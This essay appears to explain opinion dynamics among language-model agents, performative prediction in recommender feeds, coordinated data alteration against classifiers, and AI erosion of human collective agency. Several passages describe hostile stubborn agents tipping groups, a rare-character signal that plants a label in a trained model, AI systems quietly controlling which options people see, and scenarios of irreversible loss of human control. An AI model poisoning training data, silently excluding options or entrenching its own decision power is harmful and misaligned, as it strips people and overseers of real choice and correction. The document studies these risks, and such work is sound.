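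The paper reports that this size grows exponentially with scores on a standard knowledge test, and compares it with the limit of roughly 200 people for informal human groups. The comparison is weak because the human limit concerns how many personal relationships someone can maintain, whereas the agents only had to choose a label after reading a complete list of everyone's choices. All the language models date from 2024 or earlier.

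The researchers shuffled the labels to remove mild preferences for one of them and isolate the pull of the majority. Real questions involve stronger preferences, so De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias h to the formula, giving P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]. They fitted it to nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. A bias of 0.2 has the same effect as an extra margin of 0.2 for the favoured side.

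If β is high, a group can remain stuck on the opinion its members are biased against, as long as the bias h is below h_c = k − artanh(k)/β, where k = √(1 − 1/β). When β = 2, h_c is about 0.27, so a group with a bias of 0.2 can get stuck, but one with a bias of 0.3 eventually leaves that opinion.

In one example, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they consistently moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, almost every run ended with that opinion. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents always returned to renewable energy. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where Gemma groups can get stuck. In a further test of 20 pairs per language model, the predicted limit correctly separated groups that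 stayed stuck from groups that recovered.

The paper calls the stuck state "misaligned", meaning only that the group departs from the choice it would make from an even start, not that the choice conflicts with human values. The paper also warns that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group permanently, but its main illustration uses a large number, with 35 stubborn agents joining 50 ordinary ones.

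Group size also matters in the naming game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can amplify individual biases, override them or create new ones, and that the effect of group size does not follow a steady trend. Equations for very large groups predict the outcome only above a critical size, so a test on ten agents may be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave.

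### Predicting whole communities

Agents in these experiments exchange only labels, whereas those in *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) argue in short written messages. The paper reports simulations of 9,600 communities, each with 32 agents that exchanged messages over eight rounds. The agents either answered 40 two-option mathematics questions or agreed or disagreed with 20 political statements. They were connected by a fixed network in which each link was marked as friendly or unfriendly.

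The researchers again borrowed an equation for magnets. The equation makes the probability that an agent holds an opinion in the next round depend on the opinions of its friendly neighbours, those of its unfriendly neighbours, and its own leaning on the question. The researchers fitted the strength of each influence to the data.

They measured the fit with balanced accuracy, which gives changes of opinion as much weight as the far more common cases in which nothing changes. The equation scored 75–86% when predicting one round ahead, compared with 50% for always predicting no change. The table shows results for the harder task of predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions, on networks not used for the fit. The baseline is a simpler equation in which the whole group's average opinion pulls on every agent.

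| Language model | Mathematics: full equation | Mathematics: baseline | Politics: full equation | Politics: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% | 55.5% | 77.2% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 68.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.2% | 61.1% | 69.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% | 60.5% | 69.5% | 57.4% |

Knowing who talks to whom helps a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. Rerunning a community with the same agents, question and network often produced a different type of outcome, which limits how well any equation can predict a single run. In a test with newer systems, 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the equation scored about 80% when predicting one round ahead and 67–70% over the full run.

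The fitted numbers also help explain why most communities moved towards consensus. Friendly neighbours pulled strongly, while unfriendly ones pushed only weakly or even pulled in the same direction. On mathematics questions, groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse, and friendly neighbours with the correct answer had a stronger pull. That stronger pull may simply reflect better arguments, since the equation ignores the content of the messages. On political statements, three of the four language models drifted to the right as they talked.

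### Where AI groups differ from human ones

In their review of hybrid groups, Hemmatian and colleagues describe many parallels between groups of people and groups of language models. In both, shared conventions arise from pairwise contact, and a committed minority can overturn them. Larger groups bring diminishing returns, and members give up correct answers to match a majority. Hemmatian and colleagues write that language models reproduce the human results on conventions and minorities "almost exactly", which overstates the match for minorities. Human experiments suggest that a minority needs to be about a quarter of the group to overturn a convention, whereas Ashery and colleagues found thresholds from 2% to 67% for language models.

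The review also describes how groups of language models differ from groups of people. The models tend to converge on accurate answers, and lasting disagreement appears only when researchers build in a tendency to favour confirming evidence. The political drift that El and colleagues found suggests that this advantage does not extend to questions without a correct answer. According to the review, the shared bias that emerges among initially unbiased agents has no human counterpart, but Ashery and colleagues are more cautious and call for further tests on people. Operators can also copy an AI agent at will, and a few near-duplicates can then crowd out other views.

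The review has more conjectures than results about mixed groups. One conjecture is that an AI system at the centre of a network speeds up agreement and makes premature consensus more likely on hard problems, because it handles more messages than a person could. This fits the well-replicated finding that consensus in human networks is reliably accurate only when influence is widely spread. A language model with two thirds of the influence violates that condition, but nobody has yet measured w and s in a real office.

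### Consensus, agency and control

Magnets align regardless of the consequences, so fitting the equation for magnets does not show that a group has agency. To test for agency directly in the naming game, experimenters could wait until a group has settled on Q, then announce that a match on M now earns twice as many points. Every agent would be better off if all switched, but an agent that switched alone would lose points at first. If the group found a way to switch together, that would be evidence of collective agency, whereas staying on Q would show only that it had converged. The Llama 3.1 groups that gave up the weaker letter do not pass this test, because both letters earned the same number of points.

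In the office with w = 0.2 and s = 0.9, raising the language model's first answer by three percentage points raises the officers' eventual opinion by two. Whoever can set that answer therefore has a powerful means of controlling the office's belief, even if nobody uses it. If the model has no goal of producing a particular opinion, and its supplier does not know that the officers discuss the question, the answer influences the office's belief without anyone controlling it.

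A supplier who wanted the officers to believe the 5% figure would reset the language model's answer to 5% each time retraining raised it. This makes s equal to 1, and the officers converge on 5% instead of 9.4%. Such corrections, which an auditor could look for in the supplier's update records, would be better evidence of control than the size of the language model's influence.

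## How recommender systems and their users steer each other

The language model in the office influenced the officers through its answers. A recommender system influences people through the order in which it presents things, and it then learns from how they react. On a video feed, the loop has four steps:

- The system predicts how likely each viewer is to watch each video and puts the likeliest videos at the top.
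- Viewers respond, mostly by watching what is near the top.
- The platform adds these responses to its training data.
- The system retrains and produces a new ranking.

Each round of recommending and watching can change the ranking and may also change viewers' tastes. Someone who watches football clips every evening because they are at the top of the feed may come to like football. The platform's logs record only what people watched, so a change in taste can look the same as a change in what was on offer.

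### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In this framework the distribution depends on the model in use. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of the data that people generate once the platform deploys that model, and ℓ the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

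PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], for data Z from D(θ)

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data from D(θ) better, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formula also fits a very simple feed. Suppose half the viewers are football fans, who would watch a certain clip 70% of the time, and the others would watch it 30%. The model predicts a probability of watching of ½ + θ for fans and ½ − θ for everyone else. Based on these predictions, the feed moves the clip up for fans and down for the others, which adds 0.2θ to a fan's real chance of watching and subtracts 0.2θ from any other viewer's.

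A model trained on the original data predicts that fans will watch 70% of the time. Once the platform deploys it, fans watch 74% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, and fans then watch 74.8% of the time. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the viewing rate both settle at 75%.

| Model | Prediction for fans | What fans do | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
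| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the difference between fans and everyone else. Its predictions are off by almost seven percentage points, but they push fans towards football and everyone else away from it, which makes people's behaviour closer to certain and so easier to predict. If μ is the original difference (0.2 here) and ε is the strength of the influence (also 0.2), the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two models are the same only when the predictions have no influence.

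Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable model. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of congestion is at least 50%, and all take it when the forecast is lower. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which fills the road again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. They also show that, under similar conditions, every stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

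That bound is of little use when ε is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases with ε between γ/2β and γ/β in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. To find the optimal model, a platform has to anticipate how people will respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, compares the setting to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers react.

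### Measuring a platform's power over its users

How much a platform can gain by steering people depends on how far they can be moved. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over the users u in a population U. F is the set of algorithms the platform could deploy, z(u) is what a user does now, z_f(u) is what that user would do under algorithm f, and dist measures the difference. The "sup" picks out the algorithm with the largest average effect.

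Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a day, and under another ranking they would watch 16, 20 and 24. Total viewing would stay the same, but the average absolute change per viewer would be (6 + 0 + 6)/3 = 4 minutes a day. The platform's power over political viewing is therefore at least 4 minutes a day, and more if some other ranking would have a larger effect.

Competition authorities usually begin by defining a market, which means deciding which products compete with one another. This is hard for a platform that charges viewers nothing, sells their attention to advertisers and depends on independent creators for its videos. Performative power is a causal effect on behaviour, so an investigator can measure it without defining a market or knowing the prices, the rivals or even what the firm is trying to achieve.

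Competition still affects how much a firm can steer people. In a theoretical model where people adapt to get a better prediction about themselves, Hardt and colleagues find that this "performative power" is greatest for a monopoly that can personalise its decisions, and that competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce it to zero. They also prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of just learning from existing data.

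The number depends heavily on which changes the investigator includes in F. If F includes showing everybody a blank page, almost any popular service looks powerful. A sensible F contains only changes that the firm could plausibly make.

### The search experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power over web searches. They wrote a browser extension that modified results from Google and Bing before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three ordinary results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. The process took about 40 milliseconds, and repeating a search produced the same arrangement.

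The researchers recruited 85 people through personal contacts and email, and collected 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might behave differently because they knew about the study, and clicks on pages the extension could not read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

On Google, the first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% after moving down one place. Moving down two places cost it 27 percentage points. If the outcome of interest is whether a search leads to a click on that result, Google's performative power is at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The losses were larger when other material also appeared above the results:

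| Change | Share of its clicks that the result loses |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| A shopping box appears | 23% |
| First result moves down and a shopping box appears | 53% |
| First result moves down, and advertisements and a shopping box appear | 66% |

The last three rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

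Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. A system that ranked pages by raw clicks would therefore tend to reinforce its initial order, much as the football model settled at 75%. Relevance also mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it.

The experiment relates to a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how a regulator could use their estimate in such a case. Suppose a rival site gets 80% of its visits from Google, and 70% of those visits come when the site is among the top two results. If a change in the arrangement of the page would cost the site an average of 53% of these top-two clicks, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

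The participants were not a random sample of the public, and the Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The experiment also measures reactions to small changes that vary from one search to the next. If Google's ranking became permanently worse, people might learn to scroll further or go elsewhere. An earlier Bing experiment featured in the Commission's case had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

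### Users who coordinate their data

Users can influence the platform in turn because it learns from their data. One person's data has little effect among millions of users, but a group can agree to change its data in the same way. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a group that makes up a fraction α of the population. The platform trains on a mixture of the group's altered data and everyone else's data.

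In the simplest strategy, members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attach the label that they want the platform to learn. The strategy succeeds for a person if the trained classifier gives that label once the signal is in their data. Against a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, the success rate S has a guaranteed minimum:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α

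Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and Δ is how strongly such data favour some other label, from 0 to 1. The classifier learns the group's label wherever the group's examples outweigh the ordinary examples that carry the signal but have a different label. When the signal is rare, there are few such ordinary examples, so the group needs fewer of its own to outweigh them.

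If Δ = 1 and one in a thousand ordinary résumés contains the signal, a group of 0.2% of users is guaranteed a success rate of at least 50%, and a group of 1% is guaranteed at least 90%. If one in ten ordinary résumés contains the signal, the group must include half of all users to be guaranteed 90%.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, repeating the training more than 2,000 times with different groups and settings. The signal was a small, rarely used dash after every twentieth word. When they could change both the text and the label, they reliably controlled the tag by changing less than 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

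Real freelancers usually can't choose the labels that a platform trains on, so a second strategy added the dash only to résumés that already had the desired tag. Changing about 10% of these résumés, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset depending on how common the tag was, got the tag onto the model's list of skills but did not consistently make it the top prediction. Training the model for longer made both strategies more effective, so fitting the data better does not by itself protect a platform.

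The group also has to attract members. Hardt and colleagues add a simple model in which joining has a cost c, members get a benefit of S(α), and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) > c/(1 − γ). With a cost of 0.1 and outsiders getting 80% of the benefit, the group must already succeed half the time before a self-interested person would join. If outsiders get the full benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join, however large the group is. This is a problem for the dash because a freelancer who hears about it can copy it later without having contributed any training data.

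### When several groups act at once

Groups with different aims can spoil each other's efforts. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups on text classification and recommendation. In some cases, a group's success rate fell from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when another group was also active.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the guarantee to any number of groups. Against a perfectly fitted classifier, group c has

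S_c ≥ 1 − ξ_cΔ_c(1 − A)/α_c − ξ(A − α_c − β_c)/α_c

A is the share of users in all the groups combined, and β_c is the share in other groups that want the same label as group c. The last term measures the harm from competition, and ξ is an upper bound on how much of any other group's altered data contains group c's signal.

If a group of 1% uses the rare signal from before, and a second group of 1% has data that contain that signal 10% of the time, the first group's guarantee is 90% when both want the same label and 80% when they want different ones. If the rival group grows to 5%, the guarantee falls to 41%. A group may do better than these minimums in practice.

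To use this formula, a group would need to know what the others are doing. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees that a group can compute from its own data, with partial or no knowledge of the others. Allied groups can raise these guarantees by putting the same label on the same signal. The guarantees held for classifiers that the researchers trained on altered synthetic and US census data.

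The main guarantees assume that each group is a random sample of the population, although real groups often form because their members have something in common. In the résumé and census experiments, the researchers altered the data themselves, so the results show what coordinated users could do to a classifier, but not whether users would organise or how a platform would respond.

### When the feed changes what people want

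Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever the platform deploys it. This assumption leaves out lasting changes in taste. If last year's feed turned some viewers into football fans, they will react differently to the old ranking this year.

Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues train a model of users on past interactions and use it to predict how preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed. They then compare these changes with shifts they consider safe, such as those that would happen without the system's interference. They tested the method in simulations.

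An estimate of how a viewer's taste changes has to separate that change from changes in what the recommender shows them. In a simplified model, a viewer whose taste for news relative to sport is u picks news from a page of n news clips and s sports clips with probability nu/(nu + s). In January the page has five of each and the viewer picks news half the time, so u = 1. In June it has eight news clips and two sports clips. If the viewer now picks news 80% of the time, u is still 1 and only the page has changed. If they pick news 90% of the time, u has risen to 2.25, and they would pick news 69% of the time even from the January page.

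The feed may not have caused the whole rise, since an election in May, for example, could also have increased interest in news. Suppose the platform had randomly assigned similar viewers to see a balanced page all year, and the share of the time they chose news rose from 50% to 55%. The feed would then account for about 14 of the 19 percentage points. The estimate also depends on the formula for choice. If people favour whatever is at the top, as they did in the search experiment, researchers using a formula that ignores position could mistake this for taste.

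Platforms often defend recommender systems by saying that they give people what they want. That defence works only if people's preferences don't depend on the system. Suppose a viewer wants less sport in June than in January, partly because of what the system recommended. If the platform surveys the viewer in June, it will count this change as evidence that it serves the viewer well, even though the same page would have too little sport for the viewer's taste in January.

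Changing someone's taste isn't always bad, since good teachers do it. To judge when it is, Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, looks to higher-order goals for a standard. These are goals people choose on reflection, such as health or a career. If we infer preferences only from choices, anything people do without coercion satisfies their preferences by definition, including watching videos until three in the morning. Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as if maximising a measure whose value depends on that person acting against their higher-order goals. Whatever its designers intended, a feed that maximises viewing time could be adversarial to a student before an exam but not to a pensioner with a free evening.

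This standard can shift too, because a feed may influence what people endorse on reflection. An investigator could instead use the goals people had before they joined the platform, but would then count every genuine change of mind as harm.

### One agent, two agents or a feedback process

A platform that only retrains on its logs forms a feedback loop with its users. Like the housing office's recommender, it predicts what people will do but doesn't choose a ranking based on the effects that ranking will have. Retraining can converge on the worst model by the platform's own measure of error, so convergence isn't evidence that the loop as a whole pursues a goal. The users and the company have goals, but it doesn't follow that the loop has one.

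A platform that runs randomised tests and keeps the ranking that most increases viewing time is an agent with respect to viewing time. Similarly, a housing recommender that learned by trial and error would be an agent with respect to saving time. The platform's users do not form a second, opposing agent as long as each of them reacts separately.

Users could become a collective agent by organising. The résumé experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers fixed the group's strategy in advance. If a platform began to strip out the dashes and the freelancers then agreed on another signal, that would be evidence of a collective agent on the users' side. The platform and the freelancers need not be complete opponents, since both gain when clients find suitable people.

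A platform and its users could form a single agent only if they adapted together towards a joint outcome. A navigation app and its drivers might do this if the app spread traffic across the city, drivers accepted slower routes for that purpose, and both adjusted when this stopped working. Most feeds give users no such purpose and little information about one another, so single agents of this kind are probably rare.

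The football example suggests how an auditor might distinguish a platform that steers from one that only retrains. Once retraining settles, the retraining platform's prediction for fans matches their behavior, at 75%. The steering platform predicts 83% when the actual figure is 77%. If that exaggeration disappeared for clips whose position the platform set at random, where predictions can't influence viewing, the difference would be evidence of steering. A platform could also steer through the ranking alone, without exaggerating its predictions, so the auditor would need to see which rankings the platform tested and why it kept the one it did.

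## Which coalitions of people and AI systems can decide

Influence weights and performative power measure how far one member of a network can move the others. In a group that votes, the rules also determine which sets of members are decisive coalitions, meaning that their agreement settles the group's choice whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Its members need not be allies. In the housing office, any two officers could decide a case, so Adler and Banerjee were decisive against Ms Duran without ever discussing hers.

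Suppose the council replaces the office's vote with a committee of five seats. Adler, Banerjee and Cole hold three of them, and AI systems hold the other two. Any three votes carry a decision, which gives ten minimal decisive coalitions:

- One consists of all three people.
- Six consist of two people and one AI system.
- Three consist of one person and both AI systems.

The people can still decide anything on which all three agree. Whenever they split, the winning side includes at least one AI system.

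### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use decisive coalitions to track how much say people have in collective decisions. Their report, published by the research organisation RAND, proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. It also describes three routes by which people lose collective agency:

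- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

The housing office shows why a single metric would not be enough. When three officers decided by majority, every minimal coalition had two members, both human. If two officers retired without being replaced, the size would fall to one, but the only member would still be human. Adding two AI seats to the original three officers raises the size from two to three, which looks like a wider spread of power, but nine of the ten minimal coalitions now include an AI system.

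Agenda control may leave all these figures unchanged. If an AI system without a vote drafts the options for three officers, any two officers can still decide among the options listed. An auditor who counted only votes would miss the system's role in choosing those options.

### Two AI seats that vote alike

The count of ten coalitions assumes that the AI seats vote independently. If both seats run the same language model with the same instructions, they may always vote together. The committee would then effectively have four members, one with two votes.

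The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures what this does to voting power. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition is decisive with that member and not without. Let ηᵢ be the number of coalitions to which member i is critical. The member's power is its share of all such cases:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

With five independent seats, each member is critical when exactly two of the other four side with it. This happens in six coalitions, so each seat has 6/30, or 20%, of the critical positions, and the two AI seats together have 40%.

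With identical AI seats, the pair is critical in six cases, three where one person joins it and three where two people do. It is not critical when all three people join, because they can win without it. Adler is critical in only two cases, alongside the AI pair or alongside Banerjee and Cole, and the same holds for each of the other two officers. The pair therefore accounts for 6 of the 12 critical cases, which gives it half the power with two fifths of the seats.

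A third seat for the same model would give it everything. In the table, identical AI seats count as one member.

| Identical AI seats out of five | Banzhaf power | Minimal decisive coalitions | All-human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Each step replaces one person, but the loss of power grows from 20 percentage points to 30 and then to 50. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect this kind of acceleration.

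A serious limitation of the index is that it counts every coalition as equally likely, as if the members tossed coins. Suppose Adler and Banerjee always vote together. The committee then has two pairs and Cole, any two of these three can win, and the AI pair's share drops from a half to a third. If all three people always agreed, it would drop to zero. So the figure of one half describes the voting rule and the fact that the AI seats are identical. Measuring how much power the AI seats have in practice would require looking at how the people vote.

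Identical seats are a realistic worry. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate AI agents, at least at first, so a few actors could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. It adds that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but may have no such check on these systems. In the committee, a supplier that can change how the model votes could in effect hold the pair's power.

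### Who orders the votes

Agenda control is power over which options reach those who decide, and in what order. Suppose the three officers must choose between flats, a clinic and a nursery for the council's empty building, and that they rank them as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | flats | clinic | nursery |
| Banerjee | clinic | nursery | flats |
| Cole | nursery | flats | clinic |

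A majority prefers flats to a clinic, a majority prefers a clinic to a nursery, and a majority prefers a nursery to flats. This is a majority cycle. If the officers vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order determines the result:

| First vote | Final vote against | Winner if officers vote honestly | Winner if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats or clinic | nursery | nursery | clinic |
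| Clinic or nursery | flats | flats | nursery |
| Nursery or flats | clinic | clinic | flats |

Officers who look ahead treat the first vote as a choice between final results. In the first row, they know that flats would later lose to a nursery and that a clinic would beat the nursery, so they are in effect choosing between a nursery and a clinic. Their foresight changes which order produces which winner, but whoever sets the order can still make any of the three options win.

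With more options, foresight offers some protection if the order of proposals is fixed in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that the protection can disappear when the agenda setter chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. In their example, the setter ranks four policies W, X, Y, Z in that order and does not vote. The current policy is Z, and there are three voters:

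| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The setter has three rounds and first proposes Y. If the voters accept it, the next two rounds will bring X and then W, but if they reject it, those rounds will bring Y and then X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so Y passes and the setter ends up with W. Yet all three voters prefer the starting policy, Z, to W. They cannot keep Z because everyone knows that voters 2 and 3 would abandon it for Y in the last round.

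Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Given enough rounds, the setter always gets their favourite policy if and only if the problem is manipulable. In the standard model, problems whose policies differ in three or more respects are almost always manipulable, as is any problem in which the setter can add payments to the package.

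Majority votes usually do not cycle when the question has only one dimension. If the officers are choosing how many minutes to spend on each file, and each prefers figures closer to their own ideal, the middle officer's ideal beats every other figure. *Aggregation*, a Stanford course text, presents this restriction, called single-peaked preferences, as a way around the impossibility theorems. But an agenda setter can get around the restriction by bundling the question with others. A drafting system that always offers complete packages, such as minutes per file together with staffing and software, gives its operator more room to steer the outcome than one that puts each question separately.

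The setter's power also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which the possibility of endless reconsideration severely limits that power. A committee that could reopen any decision would therefore be harder to steer, but it might never make a final decision to house anyone.

### AI systems that draft or rank the options

Unlike the setter in this theory, an AI system that drafts options may have no favourite. Suppose a language model lists the options for the building in the order they appear in the planning file. If the officers' rankings form a cycle and they vote on the options in that order, the order determines the winner, even though nobody intended that. If the supplier knows the officers' rankings and uses them to tell the model how to order the options, the supplier has agenda control.

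Cycles may be uncommon in small committees. If every ranking is equally likely, three voters ranking three options produce a cycle one time in eighteen. An option that beats every other in a direct vote wins whatever the order of the votes, if people vote honestly.

An option cannot win if it never reaches the list, so leaving options out is the more dependable form of control. It also leaves fewer traces. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people would not know about the options an AI system had excluded.

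Some firms already use AI systems to create, refine, rank and present options to managers, according to *The Great Power Shift*, a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and the technology company TCS. The report found better outcomes in organisations that get a set of choices from AI instead of a single recommendation, and it advises organisations to redesign how they assign the right to decide. A set of choices leaves the manager more to decide than a single recommendation does, but the manager is still choosing only among the options in the set.

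Small nudges can also narrow a person's options over time. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates a person choosing actions with an AI system's help. The system computes which action is most valuable, suggests it and slightly changes the actions' value in the world. In the simulations, the person can lose many of the available options even though the system is trying to help. Setting a hard limit on how far any option's value can fall preserves the options. The loss depends partly on the simulation's assumption that suggestions change what actions are worth, so researchers would need to measure how strong this effect is among real users.

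### Arrow's theorem and the end state

The RAND model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. But a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that some groups are there from the start. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of a finite group into one group ranking of at least three options, under four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule accepts every combination of individual rankings.
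- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's ranking is complete and transitive, so if it puts flats above a clinic and a clinic above a nursery, it also puts flats above a nursery.

Arrow proved that any such rule has a dictator, a single member who is decisive over every pair of options.

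A standard proof works by repeatedly shrinking a decisive coalition. By unanimity, the whole group is decisive. Any decisive coalition with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the uses for a building as flats, clinic, nursery, the second part ranks them clinic, nursery, flats, and everyone outside the coalition ranks them nursery, flats, clinic. Both parts prefer a clinic to a nursery, so the group does too. If the group also prefers flats to a nursery, the first part has prevailed against everybody else. If it does not, the group must rank a clinic above flats to be consistent, and only the second part prefers that. Either way, a smaller coalition has prevailed on one pair of options. A further argument from the same conditions shows that this coalition is decisive on every pair, and repeating the step eventually leaves one decisive person.

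A model that satisfied all four conditions would therefore have no erosion to measure. Moon and Boudreaux track power as it shifts among several coalitions, so their model must violate at least one condition, though RAND's summary of the report does not identify which. Majority voting violates collective rationality, which is why the officers' preferences can form a cycle.

Relaxing transitivity only for ties would not be enough. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must still be transitive, the other three conditions imply exactly one minimal decisive coalition, each of whose members has a veto. That coalition could include everybody at first, and erosion would then mean that it shrinks. There would be exactly one minimal coalition throughout, so having only one would not distinguish the end of erosion from its beginning.

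The end state, a single minimal coalition, also occurs in groups without AI that nobody would call disempowered. If five people can act only unanimously, their only minimal coalition is all five of them. If Adler alone runs the office, the only minimal coalition is Adler. The number of minimal coalitions therefore has to be interpreted together with their membership.

### Is the loss irreversible?

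Moon and Boudreaux write that shifts in power "could become irreversible" and credit the idea of a threshold to "several theories". Some readers have treated this idea as a research finding. For example, The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026) attributes to RAND the finding that recovery becomes functionally impossible past a critical point.

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover control. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to exercise it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex.

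In the coalition model, people's loss of control is irreversible if the decisive coalition also controls the rules. Suppose one language model fills three of the five seats on a committee that decides by majority vote and appoints its own members. The people cannot regain a seat without the language model's votes. But if the council can still dissolve the committee, the loss is reversible. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the coalition model's list of members includes everyone who can change the rules.

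The other two reasons depend on the officers' skill at reading a file and the price of new software, which cannot be determined by counting votes. As presented, the argument for irreversibility therefore rests partly on the coalition structure and partly on plausible assumptions about skills and costs.

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) try to derive a threshold of this kind from incentives. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, they model people who need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of their own situation. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, individual learning also adds to the shared knowledge, so when AI makes people less willing to learn, everyone's general knowledge erodes. In the model, modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. This possible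 tipping point comes from how people respond to good advice. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its threshold concerns knowledge rather than votes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a number between 0 and 1 for how much effective influence people have at a given time, and a separate probability that they keep or regain meaningful agency after a failure. It does not count dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control as permanent loss. The RAND metrics correspond to the first number. An office could score badly on them in a month when software handles every case, but still have a good chance of recovery because its officers remain on the staff and keep practising.

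### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and coauthors, 2025) makes a broader, non-mathematical argument that people could lose influence even if no AI system rebels. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises it. The economy, the state and culture currently depend on human participation. If machines become more competitive than people, institutions can grow without people, and their incentives no longer tie them to human welfare. Decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to competitors who don't.

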